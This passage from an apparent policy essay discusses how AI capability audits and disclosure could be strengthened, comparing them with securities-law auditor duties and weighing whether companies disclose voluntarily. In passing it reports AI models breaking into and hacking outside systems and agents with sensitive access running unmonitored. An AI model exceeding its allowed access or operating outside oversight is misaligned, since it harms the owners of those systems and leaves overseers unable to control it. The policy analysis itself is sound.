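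The published terms do not make clear whether auditors can use unreleased models, read raw test records or speak privately with staff. Auditors report to the company's own board and, even if they discover an unreported capability, would not have to tell the government or the public. It is also unclear who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from strict entry rules.

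American securities law has a stronger rule for financial auditors. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act must tell the company's management and audit committee. If they do not deal with it and the auditor reports this to the full board, the company has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must. A capability law could give AI auditors the same duty for missing reports.

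### Would companies disclose anyway?

Some companies have disclosed much that made them look bad. Anthropic described its models' break-ins and the flaw in its first search for them. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also revealed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz pointed to its admission that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

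Companies have reason to disclose new capabilities to protect their reputation and limit their liability. The reputation of a company that sells itself as careful would suffer badly if a reporter or former employee exposed something it had hidden. Business customers who connect a model to their own systems have reason to avoid a supplier that conceals what the model can do. A company that sells shares can also face lawsuits for leaving out important risks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei lists safety decisions that cost the company money, including delaying Mythos, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial.

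This is evidence that companies do not always take the cheapest option in the table, but it is weaker for capabilities than for incidents, which the victims might have revealed anyway. A general warning in a prospectus costs little and protects the company without describing what a particular model can do. We also cannot count what companies chose not to disclose. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

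Liability can also discourage written records, because a cautious lawyer might advise staff not to write down a finding that could become evidence in a lawsuit. This is a good argument for the Moran bill's rule against using reports in court. A legal duty to disclose would place little burden on companies that already disclose unwelcome findings, and would matter most for those that do not.
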